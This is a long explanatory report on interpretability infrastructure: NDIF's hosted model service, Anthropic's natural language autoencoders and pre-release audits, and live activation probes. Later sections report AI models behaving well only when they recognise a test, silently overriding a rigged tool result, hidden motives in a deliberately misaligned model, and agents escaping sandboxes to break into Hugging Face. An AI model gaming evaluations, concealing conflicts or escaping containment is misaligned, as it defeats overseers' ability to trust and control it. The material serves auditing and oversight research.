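According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs on H200 and A40 nodes in NCSA's Delta cluster. The only published counts come from *Cracking open AI's black box*, a copy of NDIF's front page on an unrelated domain, which lists one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each. The counts are plausible because the GPU types match the official page, but they could be out of date.

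An H200 has 141 GB of memory, according to Stanford's *Introducing SH4_G8TF64.1, now with 8x H200 GPUs*, and an A40 has 48 GB. The H200 node therefore holds 1,128 GB and each A40 node 192 GB.

NDIF's paper names a different NCSA system, DeltaAI, as its main computer. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists four 96 GB GPUs per node, so Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits would need three nodes. The whole model fits on the H200 node, where the GPUs can exchange data over fast internal links.

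The copied front page marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". Hot presumably means loaded on GPUs, and warm means stored ready to load quickly. The 70B model takes 141 GB at 16 bits and fits on one A40 node, which would leave the H200s free for the larger models. But the H200 node can't hold both Llama 3.1 405B (810 GB) and DeepSeek R1 (671 GB at 8 bits), so a request for one may have to wait while the server unloads the other. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues loaded Llama 3.1 70B in 44 seconds on their own test machine. At that rate, the 405B model would take about four minutes.

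Users can also deploy other models on demand, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell among its examples.

### Who can use it

NDIF's pages differ on who may use the service. *The Fabric* states that the NSF-funded computers "will be available" to researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, but NDIF's *Get Started* page describes all its models as open for public use and offers a free key to anyone who registers. Researchers outside the United States should ask NDIF before planning a project around it. Either way, they can run NNsight and the NDIF server on their own hardware, because both are open source.

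Users also need the developer's permission to use a restricted model, because Hugging Face won't let NNsight download the model's configuration without it. Someone who wrote the request by hand could presumably avoid this check but would gain little, since the same weights are available for download.

In December 2024, NDIF first offered free access to its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, to researchers who volunteered to test its system. In October 2025, it opened a public beta of Workbench, a website for running experiments on NDIF's models without writing code.

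Workbench's tools include the logit lens. In a course exercise at Northeastern University, students use it to reproduce a published result, then design experiments to rule out other explanations, such as an artefact of how the tokenizer splits words. The lens alone isn't enough to settle such questions, and the course covers interventions in a later week.

### From the user's computer to the GPUs and back

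Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the path of a request to a model split over several GPUs:

1. NNsight packs the experiment into a message and sends it to NDIF's front end, a web server.
2. The front end puts the message in an object store, which holds data for other programs to collect, and adds the request to a queue.
3. A router sends the request to the head shard, the process that runs the first piece of the chosen model.
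4. The head shard passes the complete experiment to all the other shards. None of them starts until they all have it.
5. The shards run the model together. When the experiment uses an activation that is in pieces, they join the pieces, run the user's operations and split the result again.
6. The head shard sends the saved values to the object store and notifies the user's computer.
7. NNsight downloads the values and puts them into the user's variables.

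The shards wait for each other in step 4 because joining an activation requires all of them. Every shard runs the whole experiment, which takes extra memory because each one holds a complete copy of every joined activation. For a 2,048-token prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, saving the MLP neurons at all layers takes about 27 GB on each of eight GPUs, compared with 3.4 GB if each GPU kept only its own slice.

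Version 0.1.3 of the server, which NDIF released in November 2026, has a similar layout. One service accepts and queues requests, another loads the models and runs the experiments, and users download their results from an object store. The first request for a model deploys it. The main change is that each request now contains the user's Python code for the server to run, instead of a recorded graph.

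### Waiting in the queue

Co-tenancy means that several users run different experiments on the same loaded copy of a model. In the paper's version, the weights stay in memory and the model processes one request at a time.

If $N$ users each send a request that takes $s$ seconds, and all the requests arrive together, the median user waits about $Ns/2$ seconds. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated 1 to 100 users of Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU, the median response time also rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became more variable.

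The paper's simulated users sent very light requests, each for one layer's output on a prompt of at most 24 tokens. Real requests can be much longer. Patching took about two seconds per run in the paper's tests, so a researcher who patches each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B in a single session would need about 2 minutes 40 seconds. If requests run in order of arrival, a student who wants a single vector from the same model has to wait for that session to finish. Users of other models don't wait, because each model has its own GPUs.

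Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues plan to put several users' prompts into one batch and give each experiment access only to its own rows. This should help a lot with short prompts, because the GPU spends most of the run reading weights, and one read can serve many prompts. But every experiment in the batch would have to wait at each layer for the slowest intervention, so a service would still need to run experiments with slow interventions separately.

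### Keeping users apart

The original design relied on the intervention graph to keep users from interfering with each other. Each experiment's changes lasted only for its own run, and users worked with copies of the model's parameters. Now that users send Python code, the server itself has to prevent this interference.

The current server treats each request as trusted or untrusted. Trusted code runs in the same process as the model, so it could permanently alter a weight, and later users would unknowingly get results from a damaged model. If the operator hasn't set up authentication, the server treats every request as trusted unless the request specifies otherwise. This default is reasonable for a researcher running a private server, but NDIF tells operators to change it before anyone else can reach the server.

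A server can run untrusted code in a separate process started just for that request. NDIF's Docker Compose setup does this, but its ready-made image and its installation from source don't. NDIF's package page doesn't specify whether the public service does.

According to the page, the separate process is "not a security boundary". It should protect the model from crashes and accidental changes to its weights, but it can still read files or open network connections unless something else prevents it. Open weights aren't secret, so the main risk is to other users' prompts and unpublished results, which pass through the same system.

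Models can also include code, because some developers publish Python files with their weights. A trusted request can deploy a model that runs these files. If a service lets users deploy any model, its operators therefore have to decide whether to trust the model's developers as well as the user.

### Compared with renting a cluster

A supercomputing centre or cloud company gives a researcher whole machines for a period. The researcher loads the model, manages its memory and pays for the machines even when they are idle. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, eight H200s cost $192 for an eight-hour day, though a researcher trying out ideas might use them for only a few minutes. NDIF accepts jobs that last a fraction of a second, but its users don't control the software version and can't occupy the GPUs for days.

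Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the two approaches on OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They measured how long it took to set up each model and then to run activation patching on 32 prompts. Times are in seconds, and the last column divides the setup time that NDIF saves by the time it adds to each run:

| OPT model | Setup, own machine | Patching, own machine | Setup, NDIF | Patching, NDIF | Break-even, in runs |
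|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 2.7B | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 4 |
| 6.7B | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 11 |
| 13B | 6.0 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 16 |
| 30B | 11.3 | 0.91 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 29 |
| 66B | 23.7 | 1.89 | 0.4 | 2.74 | 27 |

Patching was slower through NDIF at every model size. Communication added 0.3 to 0.9 seconds per run, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe as roughly constant. NDIF saved time only because its models were already loaded. They conclude that remote execution is faster from about 3 billion parameters up, but in their figures NDIF is already faster at 1.3 billion for a single run that includes loading.

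A researcher normally loads a model once and then runs many experiments, so NDIF's delay on each run eventually cancels out the loading time it saves. This happens after about 27 runs with OPT-66B and about 114 with Llama 3.1 70B, which took longer to load and had a smaller delay per run. Patching each layer of Llama 3.1 70B at two token positions takes 160 runs, so a laboratory that already has suitable GPUs would finish that experiment sooner on its own machine. The stronger argument for NDIF is that most researchers don't have such GPUs.

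The comparison also assumes that NDIF has the model ready and nobody else is waiting. A warm model still has to load first, and on a busy day the wait in the queue could easily be longer than the loading time saved.

In the paper's comparison, the volunteer network Petals kept up with NDIF at ordinary inference but not at activation patching. Petals had to send the residual stream to the user and back, while NDIF computed the score on the server and returned only the score. Each system ran on a single GPU, so the test didn't include the delays between Petals volunteers' machines or the time NDIF needs to combine activations from several GPUs.

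None of these tests used a model with more than 70 billion parameters. The paper gives no timings for Llama 3.1 405B, although NDIF was already offering the model to volunteers.

### The European pilot

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025) describes a trial of NDIF's software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025 as part of a master's programme. The team chose 16 researchers from seven European countries out of 29 applicants. One criterion was whether the proposed experiments would run on the available hardware, a single server with eight 48 GB NVIDIA A6000 GPUs.

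The server mainly hosted three models. The memory figures for the weights assume 16 bits per parameter:

| Model | Weights | GPUs | Memory on those GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.2 GB | 1 | 48 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 GB | 2 | 96 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 141 GB | 5 | 240 GB |

The two larger models are Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on answers from R1. The three models' weights fill about 41% of the server's GPU memory, but the models occupied all eight GPUs because no two could share one. GPT-2 Small, which has a quarter of a gigabyte of weights, therefore took up a whole 48 GB GPU. The team also had to find the right number of GPUs for each model by trial and error.

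Usage grew over the six weeks to more than 700 requests on the busiest day, or about one every two minutes on average. The server handled most of them, but models sometimes froze and some experiments stopped before finishing. Splitting a model across GPUs occasionally caused crashes when an experiment accessed the model's weights. The load was light for a public service, so these faults probably came more from the software than from a lack of computing power.

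Some activation downloads took up to 30 minutes. Heithoff and colleagues don't give the connection speed, but at 10 MB per second, a 30-minute download would be 18 GB, which holds the residual stream at every layer of a 70B Llama model for only about 14,000 tokens. Users asked for compressed downloads and for ways to chain steps on the server, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. Chaining steps would help more than compression because the activations could stay on the server.

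Participants gave eDIF an average of 4.2 out of 5 for getting started and ease of use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. About half estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, 33% estimated 30–50%, and one participant estimated more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues don't give the number of responses but acknowledge that it was low. The shares and both ratings are consistent with six respondents. These results are weak evidence, especially as the respondents had applied to use the service and estimated their own time savings.

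The team also tried to run the software on a supercomputer at Friedrich-Alexander University with eight AMD MI300X GPUs, each with 192 GB of memory. PyTorch needed only small changes for AMD's hardware. The cluster's rules were a bigger obstacle because they didn't allow Docker, which NDIF uses to package its programs, and limited how long a job could run. A service that keeps models loaded for unpredictable requests can't work well under such limits. The team hosted Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, on a server there but reports no measurements of it.

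After the pilot, Ansbach kept its server running for selected users and negotiated with Heilbronn University for access to H200s. Heithoff and colleagues plan quotas or reserved time slots so that no group can take over the service.

### What fits on eight H200s

With 1,128 GB, NDIF's H200 node can hold most of the very large open-weight models, but often only at reduced precision. The table gives the highest of three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) at which each model's weights fit:

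| Model | Highest precision that fits | Weights | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 bits | 810 GB | 318 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8 bits | 671 GB | 457 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 bits | 744 GB | 384 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 8 bits | 1,050 GB | 78 GB |
| Kimi K3 | None | 1,400 GB at 4 bits | None |

At 8 bits, Mistral Large 4 would leave less than 10 GB on each GPU for the KV cache and the user's activations, so a 4-bit copy is more realistic. CoreWeave's *Specifications and availability for the H100 (InfiniBand) GPU instance* also recommends quantized versions of recent large models for a single node of eight H100s. NDIF might need a commercial licence from Mistral to host the model.

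If Moonshot AI's figure of 2.8 trillion parameters is right, Kimi K3 exceeds the node's memory by 272 GB even at exactly 4 bits per weight. Moonshot trained the model for 4-bit weights, so rounding them further would produce a model that its developer never tested. Two H200 nodes would hold it. NDIF's A40s nominally have enough memory to cover the shortfall, but they are slower and spread across six machines.

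Even Llama 3.1 405B leaves only about 40 GB free on each of the eight GPUs after the weights are loaded. If every GPU keeps a complete copy of the saved values, that space holds the residual stream at all layers for at most 9,600 tokens, before counting the KV cache or working memory. For a transcript of 100,000 tokens, the KV cache takes 6.5 GB per GPU and each saved layer 3.3 GB, so a user could save at most ten layers per run and would need thirteen runs to capture all 126. An NDIF server could reduce this problem by moving saved values to CPU memory during the run.

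Training a sparse autoencoder on the 405B model through NDIF would be possible but would leave little time for other users. A project that ran a billion tokens through the model would take about three days and occupy the only NDIF node large enough for it. NDIF is much better suited to patching, steering and small probes, where a user needs the model for seconds or minutes.

### Usage and funding

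According to the copied front page, more than 110 papers have used NDIF or NNsight, and the project's Discord group has more than 1,200 members. NDIF also claims users at more than 100 universities and laboratories. These figures show wide interest in the tools, but they don't separate users of the public service from the many researchers who run NNsight on their own GPUs. NDIF's public pages don't report daily requests, waiting times or how much of the work uses the 405B model.

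It is also hard to identify studies that couldn't have happened without the service. The 2026 conference abstract *NDIF* credits it with contributing to research on how language models represent concepts in several languages, track people's beliefs and process sentences, but doesn't name the models. If a study used Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers could have run it on a single GPU. A list of papers by model size would be better evidence that researchers need the service, and NDIF could compile one from its request records.

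The NSF grant supports NDIF, and the project also works with PIT-UN, a network of 63 universities and colleges, on workshops and teaching materials. NDIF's description of its funding doesn't include the grant's size, its end date, or who will pay for the service afterwards. This matters for any project that will need the same model for several years. If the service ended, a research group could keep its NNsight code and run its own NDIF server, but to continue with a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B it would also have to find the GPUs.

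## Activation infrastructure inside frontier laboratories

Staff at frontier laboratories don't need a service like NDIF because they have the weights, the GPUs and colleagues who wrote the software that runs the model. Anthropic's researchers were already running remote experiments through Garçon in 2021. Outsiders know about later work mainly from the companies' own publications, which describe three uses of activations. Researchers run stored prompts through a model to develop methods, audit teams examine a new model before release, and probes check activations while customers use the model.

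Most of the detail about this infrastructure comes from Anthropic, and some comes from Google DeepMind. Both companies are describing their own systems, and outsiders can't repeat the work because neither company publishes the weights of those models. Readers also can't infer from these accounts what OpenAI, Meta or xAI can do.

### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's method for translating activations into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model being studied. One copy, the activation verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

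In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 has to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA works on the newline after this line:

1. The target processes the text, and software captures the residual stream at the newline from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the software replaces that token's embedding with the captured activation, scaled by a constant.
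3. The verbalizer generates up to about 500 tokens of text. Here the text mentions a rabbit, a word that hasn't yet appeared in the couplet.
4. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the captured one, processes this text. A learned map turns its final vector into an estimate of the original activation.

Training minimises the average squared error between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h),$$

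where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it generates its words one at a time and gradients can't pass back through those choices. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor's error determines each description's score, and training makes those with lower error more likely.

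A plain copy of the target writes nonsense when it first receives an activation as input. Anthropic therefore began by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations. This training alone brought the variance explained to 30–40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 60–80%.

A description with a good score can still contain false statements. In the couplet example, the verbalizer also quoted a line about a white jacket that isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

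They also tested whether the rabbit in the description affected the model's choice of rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the residual stream at the newline. With enough steering, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, but it is evidence that the description captured something the model uses to choose its rhyme.

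### What an NLA needs

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on two servers with eight H100s each and raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at $3 per GPU-hour, which many university groups could afford. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the process may take a prohibitive amount of computing and time at frontier scale.

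Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its Claude models, but Llama 3.1 405B can be used to estimate how much memory the training would need. The verbalizer would have 405 billion parameters, and a reconstructor with two-thirds of the layers would have about 270 billion. At the 12 bytes per trained parameter assumed earlier for lenses, the two would take up 8.1 TB, which fills about a hundred 80 GB GPUs before they process any text. To supply activations, the target also needs only its layers up to the captured one, which would add 540 GB at 16 bits.

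The training combines an inference engine, which generates the descriptions, with training software, which updates the weights and sends them back to the engine. The two usually run separately. According to SourcePulse's *natural_language_autoencoders by kitft*, Anthropic's released code uses SGLang as the inference engine and Miles, a reinforcement-learning framework, as the training software. SGLang accepts embeddings as input, so it can take an activation in place of a token.

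Using a finished NLA also takes a lot of compute. At 500 generated tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. At that limit, an auditor could describe about 3% of the tokens in the 300,000-token agent transcript discussed earlier, and would need a less compute-intensive method to choose them.

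An NLA covers only one layer, and the choice of layer can determine the result. In a test on a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle revealed the concept behind the model's odd behaviour, while NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through did not. Checking both layers requires training two more models.

However, Anthropic doesn't need to train a new NLA for every version of Claude. Its NLAs typically start from early snapshots of a model and also appear to work on related versions, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't study this carefully. If NLAs do generally work across versions, an audit team could have one ready before the final model exists.

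### NLAs for open models

Anthropic released its training code and trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. kitft's *NLA Models* lists the Llama verbalizer at 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor at 47 billion. At 16 bits, the verbalizer and Llama itself together need about 283 GB, so a researcher could describe Llama's activations with four 80 GB GPUs. Publishing a Claude NLA, however, would mean publishing a lightly retrained copy of Claude.

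Researchers without GPUs can use the Gemma 27B and Llama NLAs through Neuronpedia. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists a default limit of 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours. The default limit is enough to explore individual prompts, and researchers can ask for a higher one.

Others have already trained their own natural language autoencoders. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports that 800 steps of reinforcement learning raised the variance explained from 53% to about 78%. This suggests that the training method works outside Anthropic, at least on a 27-billion-parameter model. The result doesn't show whether the descriptions are accurate, and all these models are far below frontier scale.

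### Gradients through production models

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al.), a study of the concepts that a model can put into words if asked. It mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and included some analyses on Opus 4.6. The study needed a way to compute gradients, which inference engines don't provide.

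Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a variant of the logit lens. Before applying the output matrix, the Jacobian lens multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates the layers in between:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Each entry in the matrix measures how much a small change in one number of the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes one number of the final stream, on average, at the same token or a later one. To calculate the matrix, the software runs a prompt through the model, keeps the activations, and then runs one backward pass through the layers for each number in the final stream.

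Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, that would require 16.4 million backward passes covering 2.1 billion token positions. A backward pass that doesn't compute weight gradients takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the job would need roughly 1,200 H200-hours at the rate assumed earlier, or $3,600. The same passes produce the matrices for all layers. Using only ten prompts would cost about $36, and in Anthropic's tests ten were enough to beat the logit lens and a trained lens.

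The lens involves far less data than a sparse autoencoder. The 1,000 prompts contain 128,000 tokens, and each finished matrix for the Llama-sized model would take 0.5 GB. The harder requirement is software that can run gradients through a model split across many GPUs. The acknowledgements thank Anthropic's training and inference teams for supporting interpretability work on production models, and the author contributions credit Mateusz Piotrowski with building infrastructure to make the lens efficient to compute.

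The experiments also required the ability to modify activations throughout the model. In one, the researchers injected a concept and, at every layer and token, held selected components of the residual stream at their values from an earlier, unmodified run. An outside group could implement the same experiment on an open-weight model with NNsight. Anthropic has published code for the lens, and Neuronpedia hosts it for open models.

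Some results are fragile even with full access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a prompt that asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. The answer depended on small changes to the prompt and on rounding differences during the run, and the experiment didn't seem to work through the public API. Outsiders therefore can't reliably reproduce the behaviour or the activations behind it.

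### Audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Opus 4.6 and of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The same happened with four other languages in four other transcripts. The auditors suspected the cause was training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

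In the second case, the auditors rigged a code-execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The auditors checked this with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to the answer. The graphs showed the same early calculation.

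In both cases the auditors got a hypothesis from the NLA and confirmed it by other means, using the training data and a sparse autoencoder for the same model. An outside auditor with access only to activations could have tested the second hypothesis but not the first.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 NLA descriptions referred to an evaluation. Producing these descriptions still requires generating up to 25,000 tokens per transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the share of transcripts counted as 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

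Sampling so few tokens can miss the passage auditors are looking for. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often missed it, so the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did. The percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

To check the measure, the researchers added a vector for "this is a test" to the residual stream at every layer while the model generated text. The NLA then flagged more transcripts, and fewer when they subtracted the vector. The audit of Opus 4.6 had already used such steering on nine alignment tests. Anthropic's auditors can therefore change activations at all layers of a production model during generation, across whole test suites.

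An automated auditor had to find the hidden motive behind the behaviour of the misaligned version of Haiku 3.5 without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% without one.

### Tooling and turnaround in system cards

A system card is a company's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse-autoencoder features among the methods its auditors tried as practical tools. Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* included a section on large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts.

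*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos card, describes a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic trained on a snapshot from the model's later training, again about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Its features included ones for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. A companion summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated pipeline that samples training transcripts and flags these features.

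Anthropic considers NLAs too compute-intensive for this kind of monitoring during training. A sparse autoencoder needs little enough compute to scan many transcripts, and auditors can use an NLA on the few that look suspicious. This applies the two-pass plan suggested earlier for long transcripts to a whole training run.

The best clue to turnaround time is a second-hand account in jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*. It says Anthropic kept the first deployable version of the model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team that included interpretability researchers ran about twelve light assessments in parallel. Nobody could train a new sparse autoencoder, test it and interpret its features in that time alongside the other work, so any that the team used must have existed beforehand. The account doesn't establish that the activation studies in the card took place within those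 24 hours.

Anthropic repeated this kind of analysis for Claude Opus 4.7, so it is no longer a one-off experiment. But three audits by one company are a short record, and a system card that describes a finding gives little idea of how many GPUs or people the analysis required.

### Probes on live traffic

Reading activations from customers' conversations is a much narrower task than an audit. The model computes the activations anyway, so the extra work is running a small classifier at a fixed point in the model, and only the classifier's score has to leave the GPU. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, a linear probe on one layer takes about 33,000 operations per token, compared with 810 billion for the model itself.

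Kramár and colleagues say their work informed the deployment of probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. Some of the middle-layer cyberattack probes described earlier use attention to give more weight to the important tokens:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{h} \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}\, v_h^\top y_j}{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}},$$

where $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small MLP, and $q_h$ and $v_h$ are learned vectors for head $h$. This looks as if it needs all the tokens again whenever a new one arrives, but Kramár and colleagues point out that it doesn't. A server can keep the upper and lower sums for each head and add one term to both.

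Each request in a batch needs its own sums. With prefix caching, the engine must also restore the sums for the shared prefix, or the probe would skip the cached part of the conversation.

A probe alone makes more mistakes than the companies want, so both pair it with a language model that acts as a slower classifier. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The system accepts requests that score below $\tau_1$, flags those above $\tau_2$ and sends the rest to the language model. The language model accounts for almost all the cost, so sending it 8% of requests costs about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them.

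Forwarding 8% of requests from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either one alone, although the margins of error were wide. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that it forwarded only about 2% of requests. These results come from test datasets, so they aren't error rates for the deployed system. The error measure counts false alarms most heavily, because many harmless programming questions resemble attacks.

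Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a probe screens all of Claude's traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, adding about 1% to total computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the same system, reports that it uses one-fortieth as much computing as Anthropic's earlier classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

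*From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, a summary from the United Nations University, adds that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. The final decision gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier. Running the old classifier on only 5.5% of exchanges would cut its compute about 18-fold, so the rest of the 40-fold saving must come from a classifier that needs less compute or is run more efficiently.

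The 0.05% figure is an upper limit on the false alarm rate, since some of the refusals were presumably correct. It doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed, because nobody has labelled all the traffic. The 1% figure measures computation, not delay. A probe should add almost no delay if its arithmetic stays on the GPU, but a user whose exchange goes to the second classifier may have to wait if the service holds back the answer until that classifier finishes.

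Engineers choose a live probe's layer and calculation in advance, and the system discards the rest of the activations as usual, so a laboratory's researchers can't run any experiment they like on customers' conversations. Because changing the model also changes its activations, somebody has to rerun labelled examples through each new version before it goes into service, capture the chosen layer, and retrain the probe or confirm that the old one still works.

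## What outside researchers can reach, and the case for more

Anthropic's auditors can change activations at every layer of a Claude model, while its customers get only the text. There are several degrees of access between the two. Each row of this table normally includes everything in the rows above it:

| Access | What the researcher can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send prompts and read the answers | Most commercial APIs |
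| Token probabilities | See how likely the model rated the leading alternatives | Some commercial APIs |
| Chosen activations | Read vectors, or summaries of them, at places the host selects | Neuronpedia |
| Full read and write | Capture and change activations anywhere in the model, on the host's hardware | NDIF |
| The weights | Copy, retrain or rewrite the model without a host | A downloaded copy of Kimi K3 |

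Suppose an auditor suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. With outputs alone, the auditor can search the model's text for remarks about testing. Token probabilities can reveal a change too small to affect the text, such as the probability of a refusal falling from 99% to 70% when the prompt looks less like a test. With activations, the auditor can train a probe to detect this recognition even when the model writes nothing about it. With write access, the auditor can suppress the recognition and see whether the behaviour changes.

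*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how Anthropic ran this last experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but wrote in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. The researchers contrasted sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario" to find directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. When they steered the model away from those directions, it mentioned tests less often, and for some directions it misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

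Even when steered, the model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. But someone with access only to outputs would have seen zero cases of misbehaviour in 100, and could only have tried to write more convincing scenarios.

An investigator may also need things outside the model, such as training data, code, internal records and conversations with staff. Goodfire was able to trace a model's unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples because the research institute Ai2 publishes its whole post-training process. Most open-weight models come without their training data, so researchers can't do this kind of tracing with the downloaded weights alone.

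Evaluators and contractors who work inside a company are hard to place in the table because they may be able to read internal documents and query an unreleased model but not capture its activations.

### How far research lags behind the models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure the gap between the models that exist and those that researchers study. They took 184 papers from a 2024 review of interpretability research and found the largest open-weight model in each. They looked up each model's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If a model had no recorded score, they estimated one from similar models.

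Since February 2023, when Meta released its first Llama models, 60.6% of papers have studied models that score below 40% on a benchmark where guessing gives 25%. A small group of papers used models that score 70% or more, and the best closed models scored even higher.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that most researchers didn't use the better open models available, and suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. Other explanations also fit the count. Researchers may choose GPT-2 because experiments on it take seconds, because earlier papers used it, or because their method is too new to try on anything harder. Papers from early 2023 also describe work that began before the better models came out.

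The count is now old, and repeating it with the same threshold would tell us little. Llama 3.1 8B scores in the high sixties on MMLU, so if researchers had moved from GPT-2 to 8B models, they would appear to have closed most of the gap, even though their models would still be a fiftieth of the size of the 405B model. A better measure would compare each paper's model with the best open model available when the work began. Only one of the five capture tools for vLLM has published results on models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that the gap in size persists.

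Renting GPUs for a short study costs relatively little. Kimi K3 needs two servers with eight H200s each, which cost $384 for an eight-hour day at $3 per GPU-hour. But getting the model to run on them and matching up the pieces of its activations may take an engineer weeks. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, estimates that the hardware and engineering become unmanageable for most academics at about 100 billion parameters.

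### The Hugging Face inquiry

Outside researchers with money and engineering skill still need the developer's permission to study a closed model's activations. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

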